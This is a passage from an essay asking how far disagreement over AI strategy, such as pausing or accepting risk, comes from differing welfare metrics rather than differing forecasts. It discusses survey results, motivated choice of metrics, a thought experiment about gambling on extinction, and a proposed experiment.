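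Some people care about things that no welfare metric includes. Berg, who worked on the AE Studio surveys, reports that when alignment researchers' personality and values were used to predict their views on pausing AI, the most useful predictor was how much they valued liberty. This is suggestive, but the statistical model left out how likely they thought a catastrophe was, so it can't show whether values matter more than forecasts.

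### Choosing a metric to fit a strategy

People may also adopt a metric because it supports a strategy they already favour. Someone who wants to live to 1,000 or owns shares in an AI company has a reason to like a metric that counts only people alive today. Someone who has spent a career trying to prevent extinction has a reason to like one that counts trillions of future lives.

Bostrom's emphasis has changed. He ended his 2014 book *Superintelligence* by calling reducing existential risk our main moral priority, at least from an impersonal perspective, and in 2026 he worked out the person-affecting case for accepting risk. Some readers wondered why, but there is no evidence that he changed his preferred strategy before he changed his emphasis.

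It can be reasonable to reject a metric because of what it recommends. One participant in the Existential Choices discussions considered a choice between a common-sense utopia and a gamble with a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a utopia 20 times as large. If value grows in proportion to size, the gamble's expected value is twice that of the certain utopia. The participant thought taking the gamble seemed wrong, and counted that against the metric. Philosophers often test principles against cases in this way. The test becomes suspicious when someone applies it only to metrics that conflict with the policy they favor.

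The swap test could make metrics look more important than they are if people pick them to justify strategies they already favour. Two such people might still disagree after accepting the same forecasts, and agree once a researcher assigned them the same metric. But persuading one of them to change metrics would only send them looking for another justification. An experiment could check for this by showing a random half of participants that their stated metric favours a strategy they oppose, then seeing whether they give up the metric or their opposition to the strategy.

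### How large is the share?

The evidence doesn't support a single percentage. On the podcast, 11% of the root disagreements about existential risk were about values of any kind. Views about welfare played some part in about six of the 25 explanations from the debate week, and two of the nine objections to Bostrom were about metrics. None of these figures measures how many people would change their strategy if they changed their metric.

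Welfare metrics probably don't explain much of the disagreement about how dangerous AI is. Forecasts, causal beliefs and views about evidence explain that better. Metrics could still explain a large share of the disagreement about what to do, especially among people who think the risk is real but fairly low and the possible gains are very large. Nobody has measured that share, and it is harder to measure when people don't state their metrics.
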